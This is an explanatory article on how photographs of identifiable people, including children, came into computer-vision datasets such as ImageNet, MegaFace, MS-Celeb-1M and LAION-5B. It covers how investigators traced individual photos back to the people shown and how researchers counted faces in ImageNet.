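# Personal photographs and identifying information in computer-vision datasets, from ImageNet to web-scraped collections

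## How photographs of people end up in image datasets

An image dataset is a large collection of pictures, usually each labeled with a word, a name or a caption, that researchers use to train and test computer-vision software, which identifies what a picture shows. Early collections were small, and the people in them had often posed for the purpose. From the late 2000s on, researchers increasingly took their pictures from the web instead, mostly without asking the people shown. Some of those people were in pictures collected to show something else, such as a dog. Others were included because of their faces. Many were included only because an automatic crawler found a picture of them on a web page.

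The central example is ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled web images in 21,841 categories. Its makers wanted pictures for most English nouns, and who appears in the dataset depends a good deal on how they collected those pictures.

### Building ImageNet

ImageNet's category names came from WordNet, a database that groups English words with the same meaning into "synonym sets", or synsets. The synsets form a tree, with "husky" under "working dog" and "working dog" under "dog". WordNet has around 80,000 noun synsets, and *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) aimed to provide 500 to 1,000 clean pictures for most of them.

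The ImageNet team collected candidate pictures from Google, MSN, Yahoo and the photo-sharing site Flickr, according to a 2009 ImageNet poster. At the time, only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, and an engine would return at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the team ran several queries for each synset (a set of synonyms for one concept). For the whippet, a small greyhound, they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they translated the words into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidate pictures per synset on average.

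The team then hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to filter the candidate pictures. Each worker saw a set of candidates with a definition of the synset and marked the pictures that contained the object. Several workers voted on each picture, and harder categories such as "Burmese cat" needed more votes than easier ones such as "cat". To set the threshold, the team had at least ten workers vote on a first sample from every category. In a later check of 80 categories, 99.7% of the pictures matched their labels.

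That figure is impressive for the object, but the procedure included no comparable check on anything else in the frame. As *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains, the label came from the search query, and the workers only confirmed it. The instructions also encouraged them to accept pictures with clutter, several objects or a half-hidden object, because the team wanted variety. A photograph of a husky with its owner and the owner's children therefore passed as easily as one of a husky alone. Nobody was responsible for identifying the owner or contacting them.

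Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, count zero consensual images in ImageNet and in each of five other large collections. The figure reflects how curators compiled the datasets rather than a survey of the people shown, some of whom might well have agreed.

Most researchers who use ImageNet use only the 1,000-category subset made for the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly contest that the ImageNet team ran from 2010. The subset is known as ILSVRC, after the contest, or ImageNet-1k. According to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers first chose the categories at random and removed obscure ones by hand. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, and did not change the list after that. The 2012 version has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000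 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers took the training images directly from ImageNet and collected the others in the same way.

### Three reasons for being in a dataset

ILSVRC is an object dataset, and most of the people in it appear incidentally in images that the curators collected to show something else, such as a barber chair or a beer bottle. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) count only three people categories among the thousand (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), yet they found faces in 17% of the images. The full ImageNet also includes images collected specifically to show people, because WordNet, the source of its categories, has a large branch of nouns for kinds of person. The ImageNet team has since removed 2,702 of those categories (ImageNet, 2021).

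A face-recognition dataset groups face images by the person shown so that a system can learn to tell individuals apart, and everyone in it is included deliberately. In *About Face*, Raji and Fried (2021) surveyed 133 face datasets from 1976 to 2019 and described how the sources changed. For FERET, a US government-funded dataset from the 1990s, photographers took pictures of 1,199 people in 15 sessions over three years, as part of a programme that cost $6.5 million. Papers on datasets of that period often mention the subjects' informed consent. Labeled Faces in the Wild, released in 2007, used more than 13,000 pictures from the web, with unusual lighting and angles not found in studio photographs, and other datasets then did the same. Web pictures were cheaper and more realistic, but Raji and Fried conclude that obtaining consent became unmanageable at that scale.

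Later face datasets are far bigger. In *MS-Celeb-1M*, a Microsoft project, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016) released 10 million web images for the task of matching faces to named celebrities. By 2015 the best systems were nearly perfect on Labeled Faces in the Wild, and *MegaFace* (2015), from the University of Washington, proposed a harder test, in which a system has to find the right face among up to a million "distractors", the faces of unknown people taken from Flickr. In *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, Dulhanty and Wong (2020) list seven prominent training sets from 2014 to 2018, including a second MegaFace collection with 4.7 million images of 672,057 people, and mark all seven as lacking informed consent.

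Web-scraped image-text collections have no list of categories or people. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of them, DataComp CommonPool, was built. Its curators started from the archives of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies large parts of the web. They extracted each image's address and its alt text, the description a web page provides for readers who cannot see the picture, which they used as the caption. Then they downloaded the images, filtered them automatically for sexual and toxic material, marked faces with a detection program and removed duplicates. The collection has 12.8 billion samples. LAION-5B, an earlier collection of about 5 billion pairs, was built in much the same way. At this size no one looks at each picture, and people are included simply because a web page showed them with some text attached. CommonPool's curators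 acknowledged in their documentation that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset".

The shift in data-collection habits was partly a matter of attitude. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) quotes a data scientist as saying, "if it is available to us, we ingest it".

### Archives and URL tables

Curators distribute their datasets in two forms, one of which is an archive, a set of compressed files containing the pictures. One ImageNet download page offers a 109-gigabyte training archive and a checksum, a short code that lets users confirm their copy is identical to the original. If a photographer deletes a picture from Flickr, anyone who has already downloaded the archive still has a copy.

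A URL table lists image addresses with captions and metadata, such as image size or the position of detected faces, but doesn't contain the images themselves. Each user runs a script that downloads every image from the website hosting it. Raji and Fried mention sharing links as one way curators tried to deal with consent and privacy once datasets had moved online. It gives the people pictured some protection, because if a picture disappears from its address, later users cannot get it from there. When Hong and colleagues downloaded a sample of CommonPool in April 2025, 21.4% of the addresses failed, though all of them had worked two years earlier.

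Deleting a picture from a website gives the person in it only limited protection when a dataset lists URLs. The caption and address stay in the table, the same picture may sit at other addresses, and everyone who ran the download script earlier still has the file. A user who downloads the images from a URL table ends up with much the same collection as an archive would provide, minus any images that are no longer available. The main difference is in the curator's position. One of LAION's developers said, correctly, that they "are not hosting any of these images", which directs complaints to the websites instead.

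There is also a scientific reason to prefer archives. A benchmark is only useful if everybody runs it on the same pictures, and Raji and Fried point out that dead links undermine this. But keeping the pictures fixed also makes it harder for people to remove themselves from a dataset.

ImageNet has been distributed both as lists of image addresses and as image files. According to an older description on the University of Central Florida's *ImageNet* page, the public received only thumbnails and addresses, while researchers and students could get the original files on certain conditions. The project's own site still states that ImageNet "only compiles an accurate list of web images" and does not own the copyright, but it now directs users to the ILSVRC contest files on Kaggle, a data-science platform, and offers the full collection to those who log in and accept its terms. Hugging Face also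 offers the contest images, behind a click-through agreement. The seven clauses of ImageNet's terms do not mention the people in the pictures. They require researchers to use the data non-commercially and take full responsibility for what they do with it, and allow them to share it with colleagues who accept the same conditions.

### One photograph from upload to model

In 2013 Jessamyn West, a librarian in rural Vermont, uploaded to Flickr a photo she had taken of a friend's family (a mother, a father and two toddlers) eating ice cream. *If Your Image Is Online, It Might Be Training Facial-Recognition AI*, a 2019 CNN story published by CBS News, describes what later happened to the photo.

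The people shown are the four members of the family. West is the uploader and, as the photographer, would normally also hold the copyright. Flickr hosts the file and sets the terms on which outsiders may fetch it. So far this is ordinary photo sharing, although the toddlers were too young to agree to it.

In 2014 researchers at Flickr and at Yahoo, its owner, published YFCC100M, a list of 100 million Flickr photos with Creative Commons licences, which allow others to reuse a work on stated terms. They were the first curators in the chain, and because they worked for the host, they needed no outside crawl. For a picture elsewhere on the web, Common Crawl or a similar archive would typically supply that step. MegaFace drew on the same Flickr list. In January 2019 so did IBM, for a dataset of a million face images called Diversity in Faces. IBM's announcement, which Raicu, in *Diverse Faces,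 Diverse Lenses*, quotes, presented it as a way to make face recognition fairer. IBM added measurements and other annotations to the faces and gave researchers the links, which made it curator, annotator and distributor at once. (For CommonPool the distributor is a separate company, Hugging Face.)

Next, the user fetches the pictures and trains a model on them. Training slightly adjusts millions of numbers inside the model in response to each example. The model does not store the ice-cream picture as a file, but models can retain particular training examples closely enough for others to detect or reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. A user can also crop or relabel the pictures and publish the result as a derivative dataset, which starts the chain again with a new curator.

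Photographs are hardest to trace after a dataset is released. Companies often keep their training data secret, as Hong and colleagues note, and download counts do not show who has copies. When they wrote, Hugging Face had recorded 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, including small subsets as well as the full pool. West learned of IBM's dataset only from a news report. She told CNN she would have felt differently "if anybody had asked at all".

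### What can identify someone

Identifying information is anything that can single out a person. European law uses the broad term "personal data" for it. The face is the obvious example. A stranger's face used to reveal little about who they were, but face-search engines now take a picture and return others of the same person, often from pages that give a name. Prabhu and Birhane warn that anyone can do this to the people in ImageNet for a small fee. Linking an unnamed person in an image to a real-world identity in this way is called re-identification.

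Yang and colleagues favour blurring faces but concede that people and machines may still recognise someone by height or clothing. Surroundings, such as a house number or a school sign, can also help identify the person.

Words in or attached to a photograph often identify a person more directly than the face does. A caption may give a full name. The picture may itself contain text that software can read automatically, as a photographed passport or a scanned CV does. Its web address leads back to the site that published it, and on a photo-sharing site the account may belong to the person shown or to a relative. Cameras and editing software also write data called Exif tags into image files. These tags record the time and sometimes the owner's name or the exact coordinates where the picture was taken. Hong and colleagues point out that some cameras record the location by default and that many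 people do not realise they are uploading it. CommonPool's download tool extracts these tags and saves them alongside each picture.

How much identifying information a user receives depends on the dataset. An ILSVRC picture labelled "husky" doesn't name the dog's owner, so a user would need a search tool to identify them. The labels in MS-Celeb-1M are meant to name the person pictured. A CommonPool sample can include a caption, an address and coordinates, and two details that are harmless separately may identify someone when combined.

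### What a Creative Commons licence settles

Curators who worked from Flickr could point to the photographs' Creative Commons licences as permission to use them. Such a licence gives strangers advance permission to copy a work if they follow its terms, such as crediting the author. But the copyright normally belongs to whoever took the picture. West could license her photograph, but she could not consent on behalf of her friend's family to the use of their faces, and the licence includes no such consent.

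The problem is older than face datasets. Prabhu and Birhane, who call the reliance on Creative Commons licences "the Creative Commons fallacy", cite a 2007 dispute between a schoolgirl named Chang and the phone company Virgin Mobile over a picture of her on a billboard. They also cite the withdrawal of MegaFace and Diversity in Faces as support, but this is weaker evidence because a curator can withdraw a dataset for many reasons. Creative Commons, which wrote the licences, provides better evidence. In *Use and Fair Use*, its statement of 13 March 2019 on the IBM dataset, it said that the licences exist to loosen copyright and that copyright "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy".

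In the same statement, which does not condemn IBM, Creative Commons defends the use of public data in general and notes that fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence, may cover AI training. If so, a stricter licence might not have kept West's photograph out.

David Luebke, a research executive at the chip maker Nvidia, told CNN that many people either don't care or would be glad to have their photos used. David Shamma, who helped compile the Flickr list, thought that people expect reuse in general but are surprised by the particular use. Both were talking mainly about people who post pictures, and the family with the ice cream had not posted anything.

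The licence argument does not apply to many datasets. Deng and colleagues describe no licence checks at any stage of building ImageNet, and Dulhanty and Wong note that the large face-recognition datasets, except MegaFace, consist mostly of copyrighted pictures of celebrities.

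## What journalists, researchers and campaigners found by tracing individual photographs

Few of the people in these datasets know they are in them. Those who found out often heard it from a researcher or reporter who had picked a photograph out of a dataset and traced it to the person who posted it. News outlets reported several such investigations between 2019 and 2024, first of face-recognition datasets and later of LAION-5B.

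### How to trace a photograph

An investigator starts with the information the curators kept with the picture. Some face-recognition datasets include a name, or a code that leads to one. Datasets built from Flickr usually include image addresses, which are nearly as useful. The address of a Flickr image contains the photo's number, which leads to the photo's page. That page shows the account that posted the photo, along with any title and tags. Many people use their real name as an account name. Others post enough about themselves for a reporter to find and write to them.

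In web-scraped collections, an image's URL can be as revealing as its caption if the uploader named the file after the person in it.

When the text doesn't help, an investigator can try a reverse image search, which takes a picture and returns web pages that show it. This only finds copies that the search engine has indexed. None of these methods needs face recognition, so blurring the faces in a dataset would not stop them if the addresses and captions stayed in place.

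Flickr users can also search a dataset's list of web addresses for their own photos, if the curators published the list or somebody else obtained it. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that their photos weren't used, because it covers only the datasets with a searchable list.

### The names in MS-Celeb-1M

The researcher Adam Harvey and the technologist Jules LaPlace ran a project called MegaPixels, which documented face datasets and the people who used them. Harvey relaunched it in 2021 as Exposing.ai. By April 2019 Harvey had collected more than 300 face datasets and about 5,000 academic papers that cited them, according to a Financial Times investigation that the Irish Times reprinted as *Who’s using your face?*

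MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrity faces, was unusually easy to search for particular people. Each person had a code from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things, and anyone could look up the code to find the name. In *Microsoft Celeb*, Harvey (2021) matched the names to Wikipedia biographies, where these existed, and searched the biographies for keywords. The word "journalist" brought up 798 people and 69,219 face images, an average of about 87 each.

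The count comes from a search of the whole dataset, so it is fairly solid, though it misses any journalist without a Wikipedia entry. It also shows how loosely Microsoft used the word "celebrity". Most of the people in the dataset were American and British actors, but Harvey also found artists, academics and activists who have to be visible online for their work.

Microsoft released a set of images showing nearly 100,000 people and a list of a million names, most of them without images, for which researchers were supposed to collect pictures themselves. This makes it less clear who was "in" the dataset. Harvey picked out 24 names from the two, many of them critics of surveillance. Microsoft had distributed 104 pictures of the filmmaker Laura Poitras and 107 of the security expert Bruce Schneier, but only the names of the author Shoshana Zuboff and the former US trade commissioner Julie Brill.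 The Irish Times' *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, a reprint of a Financial Times report from June 2019, counts Zuboff and Brill among the people in the dataset, which goes further than Harvey's list.

Researchers from a laboratory linked to SenseTime, a Chinese face-recognition company, used the names that were listed without pictures as search queries and collected about 7 million more images of another 285,000 people.

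The people in the dataset whom the Financial Times contacted had not known about it. The technology writer Adam Greenfield objected both to the collection of his pictures and to being treated as a public figure, saying "I am in no sense a public person". Microsoft took down the dataset's website without an announcement in the spring of 2019, days after the newspaper's first report. It later told the paper that an employee who had since left had run the site for academic purposes, and that the research challenge was over.

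Harvey also found a friend, the activist Jillian York, in a dataset called IJB-C, which a contractor had compiled for a research agency of the US intelligence services. It covers 3,500 people, and its makers chose people with varied occupations because celebrities may not look like the general population. York appears in nearly a dozen images from 2008 to 2015. About half are stills from YouTube videos of her talks. Two others were taken by a photographer friend at closed meetings, and York considered them private. She told the Financial Times that she was shocked more by how companies and agencies had used the images than by their having them.

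The same investigation includes the strongest argument for sharing face datasets, which is that Google and Facebook would otherwise have the best face-recognition systems to themselves, because they have billions of their own users' photos. Karl Ricanek, a professor who has built two public face datasets, said he worried more about those companies than about the government. This is a reasonable case for having public datasets, but not for including York in one without her knowledge.

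### Students at Duke and customers in a café

Surveillance footage has no account name or caption to follow, so for two surveillance datasets Harvey traced the people who had used the data. Harvey searched Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, for papers that cited each dataset, checked that each paper had used the data, and mapped where its authors worked.

Researchers made DukeMTMC with eight cameras on the campus of Duke University in North Carolina, to develop software that follows a person from one camera to the next. They recorded 85 minutes of video from each camera on one day in March 2014, at a time when they knew students would be walking between classes. Some of the footage shows students entering the university chapel. The number of people recorded is uncertain. *Duke MTMC Dataset* (Harvey, 2021) notes that the original paper gives 2,700, while the annotation file lists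 1,812. Harvey settled on about 2,000.

The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019) reports that MegaPixels counted 143 verified citations from China, nearly half of the dataset's world total, and 57 from the United States. The Chinese users included two military academies and several companies that supply police surveillance systems, among them SenseTime and Megvii.

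These citations are good evidence of who did research with the footage but much weaker evidence of its use in any real surveillance system, because a company can publish a paper using one dataset and build its product on another. They also leave out anyone who downloaded the data and published nothing. Harvey acknowledges that the Chinese companies had the same technical reasons for using the footage as American and European users, who included researchers at Microsoft and IBM. The US Army helped pay for the original study.

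Press coverage led Duke's Institutional Review Board, the committee that approves research on human subjects, to investigate. The board had approved a study in a "defined indoor space", with data available to other researchers only on request. The team had instead filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website, which Duke closed on 25 April 2019. Ergys Ristani, one of the researchers, had told the Financial Times that the team put up posters around the area and that nobody had asked to be left out. Harvey's later overview, *Creative Commons Biometrics*, describes students on several US campuses as "surreptitiously surveilled". That is too strong for Duke if the posters were there. But posters are a poor substitute for asking people, and the Chronicle noted that it was unclear whether everyone who walked past saw or understood them.

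The senior researcher, Carlo Tomasi, apologised in a letter to the Chronicle and took full responsibility, adding, "I have never worked on facial recognition." The dataset was for studying movement, but other researchers used it to match pedestrians across cameras, and some of the footage ended up in a low-resolution face-recognition dataset.

The other dataset, Brainwash, was named after a café in San Francisco whose owners streamed live video of the room to the internet from a camera in a corner. Researchers at Stanford University collected the video to train software that finds people in crowded scenes. Clips show customers ordering coffee or muffins, according to The Stanford Daily's *As facial recognition draws scrutiny nationwide, Stanford research raises questions* (2020). In *Brainwash Dataset* (2021), Harvey counts 11,917 images from the autumn of 2014, with 81,973 heads marked.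 The dataset's users included researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution, and at Megvii.

Stanford had removed Brainwash by June 2019. Harvey attributes the removal to MegaPixels' report on the dataset's military users. The university's catalogue entry for Stewart's *Brainwash dataset* (2015) gives only the depositor's request as the reason, and Stanford told the Financial Times much the same. The timing makes Harvey's explanation likely, but the university has not confirmed it.

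The people in the café had not uploaded anything. Their case shows that buying a coffee can be enough to put someone in a dataset, even if they avoid Flickr and social media altogether.

Researchers sometimes defend collecting faces without consent by saying their work is non-commercial, and Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M for non-commercial research only. Dulhanty and Wong cite Harvey and LaPlace's MegaPixels findings as evidence that such conditions do not restrict how people use the data in practice.

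### Flickr albums in Diversity in Faces and MegaFace

In March 2019 NBC News reported on IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset. According to Biometric Update's *Report questions ethics of image collection for AI facial biometric training datasets*, IBM had not published a list of the Flickr accounts it used, so NBC built a tool that let users search for their own pictures. Reactions varied, and some photographers were happy for their work to make face recognition more accurate.

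IBM replied that it had used only publicly available images, that it limited access to verified researchers, and that it would remove pictures on request. But Price (2019), in *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software*, explained that people had to email IBM links to the pictures they wanted removed, so they needed to know already which pictures IBM had. One person asked IBM to delete more than a thousand images, and NBC found that IBM had deleted four.

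Price also suggested that identifying people from the dataset would be difficult because it contained no usernames or names of subjects. But the image links lead back to Flickr, and a tool that searches by username shows that outsiders could match pictures to accounts.

Jessamyn West, who took the ice-cream picture, had 15 images in the dataset. She told Axios that IBM's use of her own photo bothered her less than "mission creep", where permission given for one purpose comes to cover another (*IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images*, 2019). Much of the material was similarly domestic. In a sample that Harvey analysed for *IBM Diversity in Faces* (2021), Flickr users' ten most common tags included "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends".

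In October 2019 the New York Times used the same link between pictures and accounts to find families in the University of Washington's MegaFace dataset. One mother in Illinois had opened a Flickr account in 2005 and then forgotten about it. Fourteen years later, pictures of two of her children were in MegaFace, according to Biometric Update's *MegaFace facial recognition dataset origin raises privacy and liability concerns*. Hardly anyone posting family snapshots in 2005 could have expected this use, which did not yet exist.

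According to Harvey's *MegaFace Dataset* (2021), this tracing was possible because the download included the full Flickr address of every original picture, which anyone could follow to the account. The download also included the position of the face in each picture and 68 points marking its features. It did not include the photographer's name, although all the licences required credit.

According to the analysis, MegaFace has 3,311,471 photos from 48,383 Flickr accounts, an average of 68 per account. That many photos can show a child at several ages. Software found 4,753,320 faces in the photos, and some news stories confused the two counts. Security Today's *Facial Recognition Database Facing Potential Legal Action For Using Photos* (2019), for example, puts the number of photos at more than 4 million. The licences on 69% of the photos prohibited commercial use.

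Times reporter Kashmir Hill used a public-records request to obtain a source that other investigators lacked, the university's record of who had asked to download MegaFace. The thousands of requests included ones from the US defence contractor Northrop Grumman, the CIA's investment arm, and ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok. Harvey later searched the same record and found requests from Europol, the Turkish police and the head of Clearview AI, a company that sells face search to police forces. Such a list reveals users who never publish a paper, whom citation tracing misses, but a request does not show what the person did with the pictures.

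Many of the Flickr users the reporters contacted were surprised and upset, according to *Public Access, Private Faces*, a summary of the story. In June 2020 the university stopped distributing MegaFace, saying that the challenge had ended. Microsoft had said something similar a year earlier. Copies of both datasets continued to circulate.

### Children's photographs in LAION-5B

LAION-5B has 5.85 billion entries and, unlike a face-recognition dataset, is not built around a limited list of people. Most of its pictures have nothing to do with children. Human Rights Watch (2024) reviewed less than 0.0001% of the entries, or fewer than about 5,850 pictures, and found 170 photos of children from at least ten Brazilian states. In July, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported 190 photos of children from across all Australian states and territories, again from a review of less than 0.0001%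 of the collection.

Most of the identifying details came from captions and addresses. One photo shows two boys holding paintbrushes in front of a mural. Its caption gives their full names, their ages (three and four) and the name of their preschool in Perth. In a photo from Brazil, a two-year-old touches the fingers of her newborn sister. The caption and information embedded in the file together reveal both girls' names and the hospital where the baby was born. Some captions for photos of First Nations children in Australia name the people they belong to, such as the Anangu or the Tiwi. This raises a concern that a general privacy rule might miss, because many First Nations peoples restrict the reproduction of photos of someone who has died.

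The pictures came from family blogs, photo- and video-sharing sites, schools and hired photographers. Some were ten years older than the dataset. Human Rights Watch also searched for the pictures online and in many cases could not find them. It found no other information online about the two boys in Perth. The failed searches suggest that few people would have come across these pictures, though they don't prove that the pictures were hidden. So for some of these children, the dataset made a picture easier to find than it had been on the original page.

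LAION-5B included a close-up of two boys pulling faces, which came from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams. Whoever posted the video had tried to be careful by setting it to "unlisted", which keeps it out of YouTube's search results but lets anyone with the link watch it. YouTube's terms generally forbid people to harvest images of faces from the site. YouTube did not respond to Human Rights Watch's questions.

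LAION, the German nonprofit behind the dataset, confirmed that it contained the photos and promised to remove them. It also said that children and their guardians were responsible for taking the pictures off the internet, which it called the most effective protection. This advice has some merit, because a picture left online can end up in later datasets, but it is odd advice for the parents of the boys in Perth, who would first have had to learn that the picture was in LAION-5B. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that LAION had removed some of the children's photos by September. Human Rights Watch had by then counted 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the images it found. These figures count children and the earlier ones count photos, so the number of photos had not necessarily doubled.

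Human Rights Watch also argued that models trained on LAION-5B can reproduce pictures from it exactly, which LAION disputed. Finding a photo in the dataset does not show whether a model can reproduce it exactly.

### Misuse that does not need a dataset

Human Rights Watch also connected its findings to sexual deepfakes, fake images made with AI. In June 2024 about 50 girls in Melbourne reported that someone had made such images from photos on their social media profiles. At least 85 girls in Brazil had reported similar harassment by classmates. These cases are not evidence about LAION-5B, because the people who made the images took the photos straight from the girls' profiles and could have done so whether or not any dataset contained their photos.

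The organisation argues that pictures of Australian children in the training data help a model produce realistic images of Australian children in general. This is plausible, but the effect would come from a great many pictures together, and removing 190 of them from a collection of billions would hardly change it. Neither report tests how much those particular pictures contributed.

On 28 July 2026 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety commissioner, advised schools to review how they share images online. According to Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026), the commissioner had received more than 100 reports between January and March about anonymous accounts that targeted schools and their staff. The accounts misused images from the schools' own websites and social media pages. Here too, people took the published pictures directly,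 and no training dataset was involved.

Photos published by schools are a source of both problems. Schools had posted some of the photos that Human Rights Watch found in LAION-5B two years earlier, so a school that stops publishing named pictures of its pupils protects them against both. This would not affect copies that others already have.

### From single cases to numbers

A single traced photograph can refute a general claim. Greenfield's presence in MS-Celeb-1M shows that the dataset did not contain only celebrities. The case of the boys in Perth shows that LAION's automatic collection can pick up a child's full name and preschool. This evidence is stronger than its anecdotal form might suggest, because anyone with the data can check both findings, and LAION and Duke confirmed the main facts about their own datasets.

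Tracing individual photographs can't show how common such pictures are. Human Rights Watch found 190 photos of Australian children among fewer than 5,850 pictures. If it had picked those pictures at random, the result would imply at least 190 million photos of Australian children in LAION-5B, or roughly 30 for every child in the country. That is not believable, so the organisation must have looked where it expected to find Australian children. This was a sensible way to find examples. Human Rights Watch is surely right that its count is a significant undercount, but nobody can work out from it whether the true number is in the thousands or the millions.

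The reactions that reporters collected have a similar limit. Journalists quote people they could find who agreed to talk, and someone angry about a photo probably has more reason to talk than someone who does not mind, although NBC did find photographers who were pleased. Some of the people interviewed objected strongly, and York and West objected mainly to the new use, but the interviews do not show what share of the 672,057 people in MegaFace would feel the same way.

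These stories are also biased toward datasets that investigators could examine. A company that trains on a private collection leaves nothing to trace, so its absence from the stories does not show that it treated people any better. To find out how common the problem is, someone has to go through a whole dataset, or a random sample of it, and count the cases.

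## Counting and identifying the people in ImageNet

ILSVRC, ImageNet's 1,000-category subset, has about 1.4 million pictures. That is too many for a few people to look through, but a program called a face detector can search them all in about a day, drawing a box around each face it finds. Three groups did this between 2019 and 2021, and their totals range from about 100,000 faces to more than 560,000.

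### The 2020 census

In July 2020 Prabhu and Birhane released what they called a census of ILSVRC. The peer-reviewed version, Birhane and Prabhu (2021), *Large Image Datasets*, came out the following January. They used InsightFace, free software that detects faces and estimates each person's age and gender. It found 101,070 faces in 83,436 of the training and validation images. They counted each detected face as a "person".

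Prabhu and Birhane compared this with an earlier count. For *Auditing ImageNet*, Dulhanty and Wong (2019) had searched the training images with another detector, FaceBoxes, and kept only faces that it gave a confidence score of at least 0.9. Prabhu and Birhane report 132,201 people from Dulhanty and Wong's annotations.

The census attributes this second count to "the DEX model", as does Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), which repeats the main results. This is a small mistake, because DEX only estimated the age and gender of faces that FaceBoxes had already found. The census's summary card is more confusing. It lists "83436 images with 101070-132201 persons", but the 83,436 images are those in which InsightFace found a face. The higher number of people comes from a different detector, which found faces in a different set of images and never searched the validation images.

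Prabhu and Birhane trusted the lower count more. They thought the other method reported more faces that weren't there, and gave one example picture.

### From nudity scores to a hand search

The census also includes about 60 measures for each category, such as the average number of people per picture and their average estimated age. Another is a nudity score. To calculate it, Prabhu and Birhane used a free image classifier that estimated how likely each picture was to be a drawing, a sexual cartoon, pornography, "sexy" or neutral. They added the probabilities for sexual cartoons, pornography and "sexy", then averaged the totals across the pictures in each category.

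They then plotted the categories by nudity score and average estimated gender, and grouped them with a clustering algorithm. The group with the highest nudity scores had five categories: bikini (0.86), two categories of one-piece swimsuit (0.80 and 0.77), miniskirt (0.62) and brassiere (0.61). According to the software, most of the people in them were women, with an average age between 25 and 30.

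This left about 7,000 pictures. Five volunteers, three men and two women, went through them by hand, looking for covert photographs of people on beaches, pictures taken up women's skirts, exposed private parts, and pornography. A picture went on the list only if all the volunteers agreed. The published list has 61 pictures, although the summary card gives 62. Of the listed pictures, 24 are covert beach photographs from the bikini category.

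The list is better evidence than the scores, because people looked at every picture on it. It is best read as a minimum, since the volunteers had to be unanimous and searched only five of the thousand categories. Choosing categories by their average score also misses isolated pictures, because one covert photograph under "sunscreen" would hardly change that category's average. Prabhu and Birhane mention an explicit picture under "kimono" by the art photographer Nobuyoshi Araki. They use it to argue that context matters, although just having a copy could be a crime in some countries.

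Errors in the other direction are also possible, because a volunteer can see that a woman on a beach isn't looking at the camera but can't tell whether she knew about the photograph or agreed to it.

The paper also lists 30 categories that include pictures of babies or children. Some are obvious, such as "crib" and "bib", but the list also includes "screwdriver", "plastic bag" and "computer keyboard", which someone looking for pictures of children would be unlikely to check.

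### Putting names to the faces

ILSVRC pictures come without the names or Flickr addresses that reporters used to trace people in face-recognition datasets, so Prabhu and Birhane tried face-search engines. They report that they could easily identify some of the people in the covert pictures. Most were women, and they included teachers, medical professionals and university professors.

They did not publish how many pictures they searched, how often they succeeded or which pictures were involved, because they were worried about the "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. They told the curators about the problem and emailed one example.

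This shows that a person in an object dataset can be identified from the picture alone, but not how often a search would succeed. Outsiders can't check the matches. Face search can also return someone who merely looks similar, and the authors don't explain how they ruled this out. They were probably right to withhold the evidence, though, because it is hard to see how they could have published it without exposing the same women again.

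Women bear more of this risk, because the categories with the highest nudity scores mostly show women. Prabhu and Birhane mention blackmail, and the danger to sex workers in places where their work is illegal or socially condemned. The risk can also grow while the dataset stays the same, because a search engine that finds nothing for a face one year may find a staff page with the person's name the next.

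### A second count, with people checking the software

Yang and colleagues, who included several of ImageNet's original makers, counted faces for a different reason, which was to blur them. For that purpose, missing a face is worse than mistakenly marking a dog as one, so they needed a detector that missed very few faces. They compared several commercial services and chose Amazon Rekognition, which did best on small faces and groups. Searching all of ILSVRC took less than a day and cost up to $1,500.

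Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then corrected the results. Each task had 50 pictures, with Rekognition's boxes already drawn. The workers moved badly placed boxes, deleted wrong ones and drew new ones around missed faces. Three of the 50 pictures were tests with deliberately wrong boxes, and a worker who failed to fix two of them had to start the task again.

According to Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, the workers checked the pictures that Rekognition had flagged. If they saw only those pictures, the count omits any faces in pictures where Rekognition found nothing. But the instructions told workers that there were existing rectangles on "some images", which suggests that they saw unflagged pictures as well.

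The final count was 562,626 faces in 243,198 (17%) of the 1,431,093 pictures. About 90% of the pictures with faces have fewer than five. A few, mostly of sports crowds, have 100, the most that Rekognition returns for one picture.

To check the accuracy of the face annotations, two graduate students examined 1,000 validation pictures, 50 from each of 20 categories they expected to be difficult. Ten were mammal categories chosen at random, because Rekognition often mistook animal faces for human ones. The other ten were the categories in which it had detected the most faces, because it was likely to miss some in a crowd. Rekognition alone drew 110 wrong boxes and missed 43 faces. The workers' corrections reduced these errors to 25 wrong boxes and 19 missed faces. Wrong boxes fell from 32 to 7 for gorillas, and missed faces fell from 10 to 5 for volleyball.

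Yang and colleagues expect the rest of the dataset to have fewer errors, since they chose these categories for their difficulty. This is probably right, but they chose the crowded categories by the number of faces that Rekognition had detected, so they would not have chosen a category in which it missed most of the faces.

The workers also marked explicit areas, using the same kind of box as for faces, so the total includes some boxes, though very few, that aren't faces. The researchers went through all 1,350 training and validation pictures in the bikini category and found such boxes on 25. This does not confirm the census's count of 24 covert beach pictures, although the numbers are close, because the workers were marking things like nudity, while the census volunteers were judging how someone had taken the picture.

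### Which categories have the most faces

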